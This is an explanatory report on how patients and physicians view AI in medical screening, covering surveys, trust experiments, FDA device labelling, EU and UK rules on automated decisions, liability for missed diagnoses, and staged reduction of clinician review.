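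### From advice to a screening result

Most label experiments differ from screening in ways that probably exaggerate the penalty. Participants usually judge advice to an imaginary patient, and the human alternative is free and immediate, with no need to wait weeks or take a day off work. In the eye screening trials, where patients faced these obstacles, more people attended follow-up after an immediate AI result. Reis and colleagues also excluded the 9% of participants in their second experiment who could not recall the label, but in a clinic many patients may never notice that AI was involved.

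Reading an image is also a narrower task than giving advice. *Lower trust in artificial intelligence than physicians coexists with high willingness* surveyed 109 men whose prostate cancer was being monitored. Their typical trust score out of 10 was 8 for urologists and 6 for AI in healthcare generally. The gap was smaller for reading scans and biopsies, where specialists scored 8 and trained AI scored 7. Screening software mostly reads images, so experiments on chatbot advice may be a poor guide to how far patients would trust it.

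People's preference for human advice over AI advice may be stronger when the result is an all-clear. The American Marketing Association's *Patients Trust AI More When the News Is Bad* summarises five studies in which people were less willing to follow an AI than a human when the result was good, particularly if they were anxious about their health. Landrum and colleagues' results suggest that some of this doubt has little to do with AI. In their scenario about chest discomfort, people found advice that it was probably acid reflux less credible than advice to go to the emergency room, and the gap was about as large for the human nurse as for the AI. Both sets of findings support the concern of NICE's lay committee members that patients might not believe an all-clear from DERM alone.

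## What people say in surveys and what they do with chatbots

General surveys record people's views on AI in their own care, but lack the controlled comparisons of a label experiment. In American polls published in autumn 2026, the share of adults comfortable with AI in their care ranged from a quarter to more than half. By then, about one in four American adults had asked an AI tool for health information or advice, generally with no clinician checking the answer.

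### Why the polls disagree

In June 2026 the Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 US adults. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports that 60% were uncomfortable with AI in their own care for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, and 30% were comfortable. *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that two weeks after Pew published this, Gallup found over half of adults were comfortable with AI making decisions about diagnosis and treatment, but only if a clinician could review and override them.

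A poll by Ohio State University's medical center found that 42% of Americans were open to AI as part of their care, according to the Health Policy Institute of Ohio's *Polls* (2026). In another poll, reported by Handler, Nair and colleagues (2026) in *Your doctor may already be using AI*, only one in four were comfortable with their doctor using it.

| Poll | Published | What people responded to | Result |
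|---|---|---|---|
| Handler and colleagues | October 2026 | Their doctor using AI | About 25% comfortable |
| Pew | October 2026 | AI in their own care for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment | 30% comfortable |
| Ohio State | April 2026 | AI as part of their care | 42% open to it |
| Gallup | November 2026 | AI decisions that a clinician can review and override | Over 50% comfortable |

Differences in wording probably explain much of the spread in survey results. According to a local news report, *Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds* (2026), Pew asked about a provider who "relied on AI", which may suggest a doctor who has stopped using her own judgement. Gallup's question gave the AI a larger role by having it make the decision, but let the clinician veto that decision. People seem to have cared more about the veto than about the size of the AI's role.

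Other answers in the Pew survey support this explanation. Pew also asked the same people about eight specific tasks and let them choose between AI alone, AI with a final human review, and no AI. Although 60% of them were uncomfortable with AI in diagnosis and treatment, about half or more were open to AI analysing and explaining scans and lab tests if a human reviewed the work. Few wanted AI to make a diagnosis on its own.

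Gallup also surveyed over 1,000 primary care clinicians. *Patients Trust AI More Than Doctors Expect* (Yesil, 2026) reports that only 36% believed their patients were comfortable with AI-driven decisions, about 20 points below the patients' own figure, and concludes that clinicians severely underestimate how ready patients are. But the patients' figure is for decisions that a clinician can override, and the published accounts do not mention this condition for the clinicians' figure. If the clinicians were picturing a doctor who relies on AI, their estimate was close to the 30% that Pew found.

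The Taiwanese outlet Sun Media reports that almost half of Gallup's respondents said a clinician's involvement would greatly increase their comfort with AI, making it more important than privacy, security or cost. Without a clinician, trust in AI fell sharply for choosing medicines and for interpreting medical images, which is the main task of screening software.

Opinions also vary with age and income. In the Pew survey, 42% of people aged 65 or over thought AI would improve patients' health and 26% thought it would worsen it. Among those under 30, 31% expected better health and 45% expected worse, up from 29% in 2022. The older group's answers are mildly good news for screening programmes, which mostly invite older people. Income made a bigger difference than age. 55% of upper-income adults expected AI to improve health, compared with a quarter of lower-income adults.

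In Kikuchi (2026), *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*, 72% of US adults also said it was extremely or very important for a provider to tell them when AI is involved in their care.

### Questions that make patients choose

Questions about comfort don't require respondents to make trade-offs, but a few questions in a much larger survey did. Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, collected questionnaires from 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries between February and November 2023. About half were visiting radiology departments.

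| Choice | Option | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Type of error | Misses almost nothing, but often gives a false alarm | 46.5% |
| | Almost never gives a false alarm, but sometimes misses a diagnosis | 36.3% |
| | Makes both errors about equally often | 17.2% |
| Explanation | High accuracy, with reasoning people can follow | 70.2% |
| | Higher accuracy, with reasoning people cannot follow | 29.8% |
| Who decides, if AI and doctors are equally accurate | AI and doctor together; doctor has the final say | 72.9% |
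| | AI and doctor together, with equal authority | 13.6% |
| | Doctor alone | 6.6% |
| | AI alone | 4.4% |
| | AI and doctor together; AI has the final say | 2.5% |

Surprisingly, over a third of these hospital patients preferred a tool that sometimes misses a diagnosis to one that often gives false alarms, whereas the women in the English focus groups on breast screening feared missed cancers and did not express concern about false alarms. The survey question named no disease, so some patients may have been thinking of something less serious than cancer. It also gave no numbers, so "often" could mean one false alarm in ten or one in two. Existing products reflect both preferences. Apple's blood pressure alert limits false alarms, while DERM, the skin cancer software, limits missed cancers.

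The preference for explanations is harder to interpret. "High" and "higher" accuracy could differ by one percentage point or twenty, and a patient might give up one point for a clear explanation but not twenty. Busch and colleagues contrast their result with an American study in which 42% of people were uncomfortable with a highly accurate AI diagnosis without an explanation. But someone could be comfortable with an unexplained diagnosis and still choose an explained one.

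The question about who decides is the most informative because it described AI and doctors as about equally accurate. Patients who wanted the doctor to have the final say therefore either doubted this or had a reason other than accuracy. They may have hoped that two opinions would catch more errors than one, or wanted a person to be responsible. They also did not have to weigh the doctor's involvement against a longer wait or a higher bill, since the question included neither. Even so, about one patient in five would give AI at least equal authority, many more than the 4.4% who chose AI alone.

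Small changes in wording mattered here too. About 55% of the patients were positive about "certified" AI software diagnosing cancer. Busch and colleagues cite an American survey in which only 31% agreed with using AI in cancer diagnosis, and say it focused on AI that might replace physicians. The two surveys also differed in country and date, but imagining a certified program is very different from imagining a replacement for the doctor.

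Of the 199 patients who described their health as very poor, 56% had a negative view of AI in medicine, compared with 7% of those in very good health. Busch and colleagues suggest that depression or bad experiences of care may partly explain the difference. Screening mostly involves people who feel well, who may accept AI more readily than hospital patients do. Their views could change after a positive result.

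The survey has two serious limits. Hospital staff handed out questionnaires and displayed them in waiting rooms, and patients chose whether to take part, so the percentages do not represent any country's population. Also, 72% of respondents said they knew little or nothing about AI, and they answered in 2023, before many people had used a chatbot for health questions.

### A clinician's review as the condition for acceptance

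*Constructs Influencing Patient Perceptions of Use of AI in Medical Imaging Analysis* (Kuppanda, 2026) reviewed 59 studies of what patients think about AI that analyses medical images. In 48 of them, patients' acceptance depended on a clinician staying involved, with AI as a supporting tool. No other factor came up as often. Patients also cared about accuracy, but Kuppanda found that it did not override their preference for human involvement.

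That finding is weaker than it sounds, because a count of studies shows only how often a subject came up, which depends partly on what the researchers asked. It doesn't measure how much accuracy people would give up to keep a clinician. When Longoni and colleagues gave people a direct choice for skin cancer screening, most preferred a computer that was much more accurate. The 59 studies also include several described in earlier sections, such as the English focus groups on breast screening and the survey of patients at Chelsea and Westminster, so the review does not independently confirm them.

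In 49 of the 59 studies, the AI was hypothetical, so patients neither saw its output nor received care that depended on it. The other ten studies found the same five leading factors, and Kuppanda infers that opinions about hypothetical AI broadly match opinions about real AI. But every study recorded opinions at a single point in time, so even the ten with real AI cannot show whether patients went to a follow-up appointment or believed an all-clear. Twenty studies used new, unvalidated questionnaires.

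Greater familiarity with AI does not seem to have made people more comfortable with its use in their care. Kuppanda cites a Pew survey published in February 2023 that also found 60% of Americans uncomfortable with a provider relying on AI. The Ohio State poll found that openness fell from 52% in 2024 to 42% in 2026. These two repeated polls point to no change or a decline, although Vaidya describes patients as getting more comfortable.

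An Australian survey suggests why people want a clinician involved. In *Consumer Attitudes Towards AI in Digital Health*, Zhou, Hoda and Ling (2026) asked 275 adults about AI-written summaries of medical consultations. Of these, 88% said they would be more comfortable if their doctor reviewed the summary first, the strongest agreement on any statement about using the summaries. About 63% worried that errors by AI tools could put their health at risk. One participant did not trust AI much but added, "I trust healthcare providers to choose AI technology that is ethical."

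That participant expects the clinician to choose the tool and take responsibility for it, as well as catch its mistakes. Kuppanda's review found the same expectation, that clinicians remain responsible for what AI does in their patients' care. Responsibility and error-checking are separable, since a radiologist who rarely notices the software's errors adds little safety but still gives the patient someone to hold accountable. If patients mainly want someone to be responsible, a hospital that openly accepted liability for an autonomous result might satisfy some of them. The surveys don't show how many, because their questions about clinician review usually don't separate responsibility from checking for errors.

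Zhou and colleagues showed participants two real summaries, one by AI and one by a clinician. Participants strongly preferred the AI's for quality, empathy and usefulness, and their guesses about which was which were close to chance. Patients in the Duke experiment also preferred the AI's messages. The Australian sample was small and unusually well educated, with 71% holding a degree. A summary also carries less risk than a screening result, because the patient has already heard the doctor and may notice a mistake.

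### What physicians ask for

Patients mostly ask for a clinician, while clinicians want evidence that AI is safe and works. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,692 physicians in January and February 2026. Of these, 88% said validation of AI's safety and efficacy was important in helping them adopt it, and 86% said the same of assurances about data privacy. Their top priorities for regulators were clear rules on liability for errors and continued monitoring of products' performance after release.

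Patients who accept AI because a doctor will review it are relying on the doctor to know how often the software is wrong, and most of the doctors surveyed say they need better assurance about this. Respondents in the British breast clinic survey cared more about a clinician's confirmation than about large trials, but without such trials the clinician has little evidence for deciding how far to trust the software.

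Patients expect clinicians to take responsibility for the AI's mistakes, while physicians want the law to define when they are responsible. A doctor who is unsure whether she would be held responsible may order tests she thinks are unnecessary.

The physicians answered questions about AI in general, and most of their experience with it is in paperwork. The most common use was summarising research and standards of care, at 39%, while 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024. The association says that over 80% now use AI professionally, but 72% reported using at least one AI tool, and the higher figure includes another 9% who were uncertain which AI tools their practice offered.

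Physicians were much warier of patients using AI on their own. Most thought it fine for general questions about health and medicines, but nearly half would never want patients to use it to interpret radiology or pathology results. Since 76% also said AI helps them care for patients, many of these physicians seem to object more to patients using AI without a clinician than to AI itself. Their objection is strongest for images, because a patient cannot tell a good reading from a bad one. It is weaker for written reports, because a chatbot might explain a patient's chance of disease after a positive result, which clinicians often misjudge.

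### Using chatbots without much trust

Many patients already consult AI. *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (West Health, 2026) reports that one in four US adults, equivalent to over 66 million people, had used AI tools or chatbots for information or advice about physical or mental health. The West Health-Gallup Center on Healthcare in America surveyed over 5,500 adults for it between October and December 2025. Other estimates are lower, with Pew finding that 22% had got health information from chatbots. TechTarget reports another Gallup survey in which 16% turned to chatbots, compared with nearly three-quarters who turned to doctors. West Health's question was the broadest, since it covered all AI tools and included mental health.

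Few of these people have much confidence in what they read. Digital Health Insights reports that only 4% of West Health-Gallup respondents strongly trusted health advice from AI, and another 29% somewhat trusted it. In Pew's data, 18% of users thought the answers were highly accurate, while 48% found the tools convenient and 41% found the information easy to understand. As with the Danish eye patients, convenience may matter more than trust.

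People tell pollsters that AI needs a clinician to oversee it, but they also ask chatbots about their symptoms with no clinician present. This is less inconsistent than it seems, because more than half of the users in the West Health-Gallup survey consulted AI before or after seeing a doctor, who could still correct it. That is close to the arrangement people say they want, except that patients have to arrange the review themselves, and the doctor may never learn what the chatbot said.

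West Health also reports that others use a chatbot instead of seeing a doctor. For these people, the answer works like an autonomous result, even though no company has validated the chatbot as a screening test for their condition. If they read that a symptom is probably harmless and stay at home, they have relied on an all-clear. Screening programmes can at least roughly estimate how many cases their tests miss, but nobody can do this for chatbot users who never see a doctor, because nobody examines them.

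Chatbots may also lead some people to see a doctor sooner. In Wolters Kluwer's *How patients feel about using AI in healthcare*, 26% of patients said they had sought care sooner after researching a symptom or condition with AI. This is tentative evidence, because Wolters Kluwer sells information products to clinicians and patients can't easily judge when they would otherwise have gone. Some of the earlier visits will have caught a disease sooner, while others will have been false alarms.

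Even the figures on what people do come from surveys, and people may forget a visit they skipped or prefer not to mention it. The experiment at a Chinese hospital gives stronger evidence of behavior because the researchers could see which appointments patients kept. Access to a chatbot made little difference to attendance. But those patients already had appointments, so the experiment could not show whether a chatbot stops people from booking one. A useful trial would give a random half of people with a positive screening result access to a chatbot and count how many in each half attended the follow-up.

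### Cost and access

Some people use AI for health information because of the cost of seeing a doctor. HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026) reports that, among people who had used it for this purpose in the previous 30 days, 27% said they did not want to pay for a doctor's visit and 14% said they were unable to pay. When people who cannot afford a doctor use a chatbot, this shows only that they expect it to be better than nothing, not that they believe it is as good as a doctor.

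Survey answers change when the alternative to AI is a delay or no service. Only 16% of Zhou and colleagues' participants had high or very high trust in AI in healthcare, but 68% would rather have an AI-written summary than no summary. About 80% thought AI could make services more accessible in rural or remote areas. Kuppanda found that some patients would accept less involvement from a clinician, or even autonomous AI, in return for a shorter wait or a lower cost, while others would wait or pay to keep the clinician. Polls like Pew's and Gallup's leave out these trade-offs, so they probably understate how many people would take an autonomous test if the alternative were a six-month wait.

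Because of cost, the people who rely most on AI may even be among those who trust it least. In Pew's survey, 86% of upper-income adults were open to AI handling prescription refills, compared with 59% of lower-income adults, and the same kind of gap appeared for all eight tasks. Yet people with less money have more reason to avoid a doctor's bill. If a health service took heavy use of AI in a poor area as a sign of trust, it could be badly wrong, and might remove the clinicians residents would have chosen if they could afford them.

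A chatbot can explain a positive screening result for free, but it cannot carry out follow-up tests such as a biopsy, a retinal examination or heart monitoring. Someone who cannot afford those tests may get only worry from a free screening, even if the result is accurate.

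## How regulators decide whether an output is a suggestion or a diagnosis

Companies can offer a general-purpose chatbot without a medical regulator's permission because they do not sell it as a test for a disease. Screening software usually needs permission, and its maker has to state its intended use, which covers what it is for, who may use it and on which patients. Two programs that analyse photographs in much the same way can have very different intended uses, and the intended use largely determines whether a user should treat the output as a suggestion or as something closer to a diagnosis.

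### The official wording for four devices

The FDA sorts devices into three classes. Class I devices, such as eye charts, need only general controls. Class II devices must also meet special controls, which are tests and warnings that the agency sets for one type of device. Class III devices need premarket approval, the strictest review. All four devices in the table are in class II, so the class is a poor guide to who may act on a result.

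| Device | Who may act on the output | What should happen next | Accuracy evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal test (IDx-DR, now LumineticsCore) | Health care providers, with no eye doctor interpreting the images | Positive: immediate referral. Negative: another test later. No result: retest or referral | Trial in primary care with newly trained operators |
| Mammography aid (Transpara) | Physicians qualified to read mammograms | The physician reads the images and decides | Tests on 10,207 stored examinations |
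| Skin lesion classifier (US category) | Physicians trained in skin cancer | The physician weighs the output with other findings | Proof that physicians are more accurate with the device than without it |
| Smartwatch alert (Apple, for hypertension) | The wearer | A week of cuff readings, then a clinician | Home study of 1,863 people |

Federal regulations for retinal tests, in eCFR's *Diagnostic Devices*, require the label to warn that the device provides "a screening diagnosis only" and that it is critical to advise patients to get follow-up care. Doctors usually distinguish screening from diagnosis. The maker is less cautious than the regulations. Digital Diagnostics' *LumineticsCore* describes the product as the first of its kind "to make a diagnosis without physician input." Both descriptions fit the software, which decides alone whether a patient needs a referral. But a patient who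 reads only the maker's version could reasonably think the eye doctor's examination is a formality.

In its 2018 decision, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, the FDA also said that a patient who gets no result even after eye drops should see an eye care provider, because the failed test may be a sign of retinopathy or a cataract.

The FDA cleared Transpara, the mammogram program used in the Swedish MASAI trial, as an aid for physicians, who should not base decisions about a patient's care solely on its analysis. Using it to decide whether one or two people read a mammogram fits that wording better than using it to label mammograms normal without anyone reading them, as in the Spanish trial. In March 2026 the FDA (2026) cleared a newer version of a rival product, Lunit INSIGHT DBT, with a similar statement that it does not replace a physician's complete review.

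The American rules for skin lesions would not allow what some English hospitals do with DERM. In March 2026 the FDA moved two older devices, which help dermatologists decide whether to take a biopsy, from class III to class II, creating a new category for similar products. The Federal Register's *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices* (2026) limits their use to physicians trained in skin cancer who have already found a suspicious lesion. These physicians may not use the devices as a standalone test or to confirm a diagnosis. The order also excludes general screening and triage, for which the FDA would want more data. Another American device, DermaSensor, helps doctors who are not dermatologists decide on referrals, but its maker's summary states that it is not for use "as a screening tool."

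Of the four, only Apple's hypertension alert goes directly to the public without a prescription. The FDA (2025) clearance describes it as a basis for further evaluation and warns that "the absence of a notification does not indicate the absence of hypertension." Nobody checks whether wearers follow the alert's advice to take cuff readings and see a clinician.

### How much evidence each device needed

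The retinal test had to perform well when run by the people who would use it. Its operators had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. The trial set targets of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, and the software achieved 87.4% and 89.5% before statistical adjustment. But the uncertainty range for sensitivity began at 81.9%, so the trial did not rule out a true figure below the target. A smaller study found that results for the same person agreed 99.6% of the time across operators and cameras.

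The handheld version of AEYE-DS, a later retinal test, shows why the distinction between a referral and a diagnosis matters. In two studies that the FDA (2024) considered, its sensitivity was 92% and 93%, but only 68% and 53% of positive results were correct. That many false positives is acceptable for a referral to an eye doctor, but would not be for a diagnosis that led directly to treatment.

A different weakness of the mammography evidence is that it measures the software alone. In conventional mammograms, Transpara found 81% of cancers at a setting that flags 3% of examinations without cancer. But the software is meant to help physicians, and its advice may improve or worsen their performance. This gap in the evidence is easier to excuse because the FDA had already cleared an earlier version.

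The skin order requires makers to show that physicians classify lesions more accurately with the device than without it. The device alone must also detect at least 90% of lesions with high potential to spread, unless the maker can give a clinical reason for a lower figure. Makers must test across ages and skin types, and must keep collecting data after release unless the FDA decides that the earlier evidence is enough.

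Most members of the FDA's expert panel thought there was too little information to move these devices out of class III. The agency disagreed, partly because a physician would be using them, and said standalone use "would present greater risks." This reasoning holds only if physicians catch the device's mistakes, which automation bias makes doubtful. Measuring how well the physician and device perform together is a better safeguard than a warning on the label.

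The FDA was less strict about who receives the smartwatch alert. Makers of class II devices can often get clearance by showing that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Apple compared its alert with Viz HCM, which hospital clinicians use to look for a heart muscle disease in ECGs. The FDA accepted that both had the same intended use, suggesting who needs further tests, even though Viz HCM informs a clinician and Apple's alert informs someone at home. That seems generous, because a clinician who sees no flag still has the patient's ECG and history, while the wearer knows only that the watch gave no alert.

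The clearance gives figures for false alarms over time, which Apple's validation paper lacks. Among 187 people without hypertension, specificity was 86.4% over six separate 30-day periods, compared with 92.3% for a single period in the main study. If errors in each period were independent, about 38% of these people would have had a false alert by the end, but only about 14% did. Most of that 14% got it in the first month.

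### Results without a clinician in American, European and British law

In the United States, the FDA decides for each type of device whether a clinician must see a screening result. Federal law exempts some decision-support software from device regulation, but only if it is intended for health professionals who can check the basis for its recommendations. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images or gives results to patients.

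The EU pays more attention to the harm a wrong decision could do. Under its Medical Device Regulation, software that informs diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously damage someone's health or lead to surgery, and class III if the decision could cause death or irreversible harm. An independent body must certify software in all three classes, whether or not a clinician reviews the output.

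The EU's AI Act will add duties for AI that needs this certification. Article 14 requires makers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can override the output and stay aware of automation bias, but it does not require anyone to check every result. These duties were due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay of up to a year.

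Data protection law comes closer to restricting autonomous results. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that significantly affect a person. Such decisions can use health data only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. An all-clear that ends an urgent cancer investigation probably counts as a decision with a significant effect.

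A decision may still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR when a clinician is involved. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. If courts applied the same reasoning to medicine, a risk score that a radiologist almost always follows could also count as an automated decision, regardless of how its maker labels it.

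The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the British version of this rule for most personal data but kept strict limits on decisions that use health data. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if it lacks "meaningful human involvement", so a clinician's approval might not count if they sign off hundreds of all-clears without looking at the images.

British device rules date largely from 2002, and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) is preparing to replace them for AI. On 11 June 2026 it published two reports on what patients, the public, professionals and companies want from the new rules. One of them, the *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare Research Engagement Report* (MHRA, 2026), argues that the most successful healthcare innovations are those that have earned people's confidence. Confidence is a reasonable goal but a poor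 test of a device, since people can be confident in software that misses cancers.

The Health Foundation, a British charity, carried out research for the same commission. *The public’s views on the regulation of AI in health care* (Thornton, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) combines polling with deliberative research, in which participants learn about a subject and discuss it before giving their views. Deliberation suits medical AI because most people who answer surveys about it know little about it.

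The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) published its recommendations on 10 September. According to the government's press release, *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), the recommendations are meant to give patients faster access to AI with proportionate safeguards. The commission only advises the MHRA, so its recommendations do not change the law. The government said it would respond separately.

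### Who answers for an error

When a clinician reviews the output, responsibility usually stays with the clinician and the hospital. Label warnings such as Transpara's reinforce this, because a radiologist who misses a cancer cannot easily blame the software if she was warned not to rely on it alone.

Responsibility is harder to assign when no clinician interprets the result. Since 2019, the American Medical Association has held that makers of autonomous systems should accept liability for misdiagnoses that result directly from the system, and carry insurance for it. But a doctor who orders an autonomous test still has duties. In its warnings for IDx-DR, the FDA tells physicians to review the results and advise patients about referrals. A doctor who isn't to blame for the system's errors could therefore still be liable for failing to pass on a correct result.

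A new EU directive makes it easier for injured people to bring claims against software companies. It expressly covers software and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must show that the product was defective but does not have to prove that the maker was negligent. Courts can presume a defect in some technically complex cases.

A missed disease is not necessarily a defect, because software that misses one melanoma in 20 may be working as its maker promised. If it wrongly clears a patient and no clinician sees the image, she may struggle to show that either the product or a doctor fell below the expected standard. She might still have a claim against the hospital for choosing to discharge patients this way. A fund that compensated such patients without requiring a lawsuit would address the problem more directly. In its call for evidence, *Regulation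 of AI in healthcare*, the MHRA asked how different parties manage responsibility and liability, which suggests that the British rules are not yet clear.

Liability can also make a suggestion hard for doctors to ignore. Tacconelli and colleagues cite experiments in which American mock jurors were more likely to hold physicians liable for rejecting an AI's recommendation. The size of the effect in court is uncertain, because mock jurors judge an imaginary case without hearing expert witnesses at a trial. Doctors may still follow an AI's recommendation because they fear being held liable.

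According to Lunit's figures, its software has a sensitivity of 91.1% and a specificity of 77.6% at the default setting. If 1,000 women attended screening and six had cancer, the software would flag about 228 of them, of whom only five or six would have cancer. A radiologist would have to dismiss most of the flags to keep recalls at a normal level. But a dismissed flag is likely to reach a court only if the woman turns out to have cancer, so jurors would see that flag but not the 220 or so that the radiologist was right to dismiss. If radiologists recalled every flagged woman to avoid liability, the software would in effect be making the decision.

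Lunit's strictest setting raises specificity to 93.4% but lowers sensitivity to 81.5%, so the program would flag about 70 women instead of 228, and each flag would deserve more attention. A court would also need to know which setting the clinic used before deciding whether a radiologist was careless to dismiss a flag.

### Telling patients that AI is involved

In a Pew survey, 72% of American adults said it is extremely or very important for providers to disclose their use of AI, but they may often have no way of finding out for themselves. Kikuchi also reports that people are uncertain whether their providers use it. FDA labels are mostly written for professionals. The IDx-DR warnings include an instruction for staff to tell patients that their images will be analysed to see whether they need further examination, but Transpara's warnings are only for the physician.

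Texas requires health care providers to tell patients when they use AI in diagnosis or treatment. California requires a notice on messages that generative AI writes about a patient's health, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed them. Under the GDPR, organisations must tell people about solely automated decisions and explain the logic behind them, but this duty does not clearly cover a mammogram that a radiologist reads with AI.

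California's exemption and the GDPR require less disclosure to patients when a clinician reviews the result. Pew did not include that exception in its question. Patients may also want to know whether the clinician looked at the images or only approved the software's answer, because experiments suggest that they trust approval alone less. Disclosure can slightly lower patients' trust, so hospitals have a reason to avoid it unless the law requires it.

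### Withdrawing review in stages

Regulators could let hospitals reduce physician review of AI screening results in stages, rather than requiring it permanently or not at all. For example, a physician might approve every result before it is sent for the first 100 patients, review results after they are sent for the next 400, and then check only a weekly sample.

Such a schedule would be clearer than NHS England's advice that hospitals using DERM can drop the second read once they are confident. But a fixed number of patients does not set a standard of accuracy. If a physician finds no errors in the first 100 cases, the true error rate could still be around 3%. In Salford, dermatologists' checks led to cancer being found in about one in 78 of the lesions that DERM would have discharged. At that rate, there is about a 28% chance that 100 discharges would include no missed cancers.

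A missed melanoma can be fatal, so cancer screening would need a much longer first stage and a more reliable check than a second opinion on the same photograph. Hospitals could follow up every patient in the first stage through cancer registries, and restore full review if missed cancers exceeded a limit set in advance.
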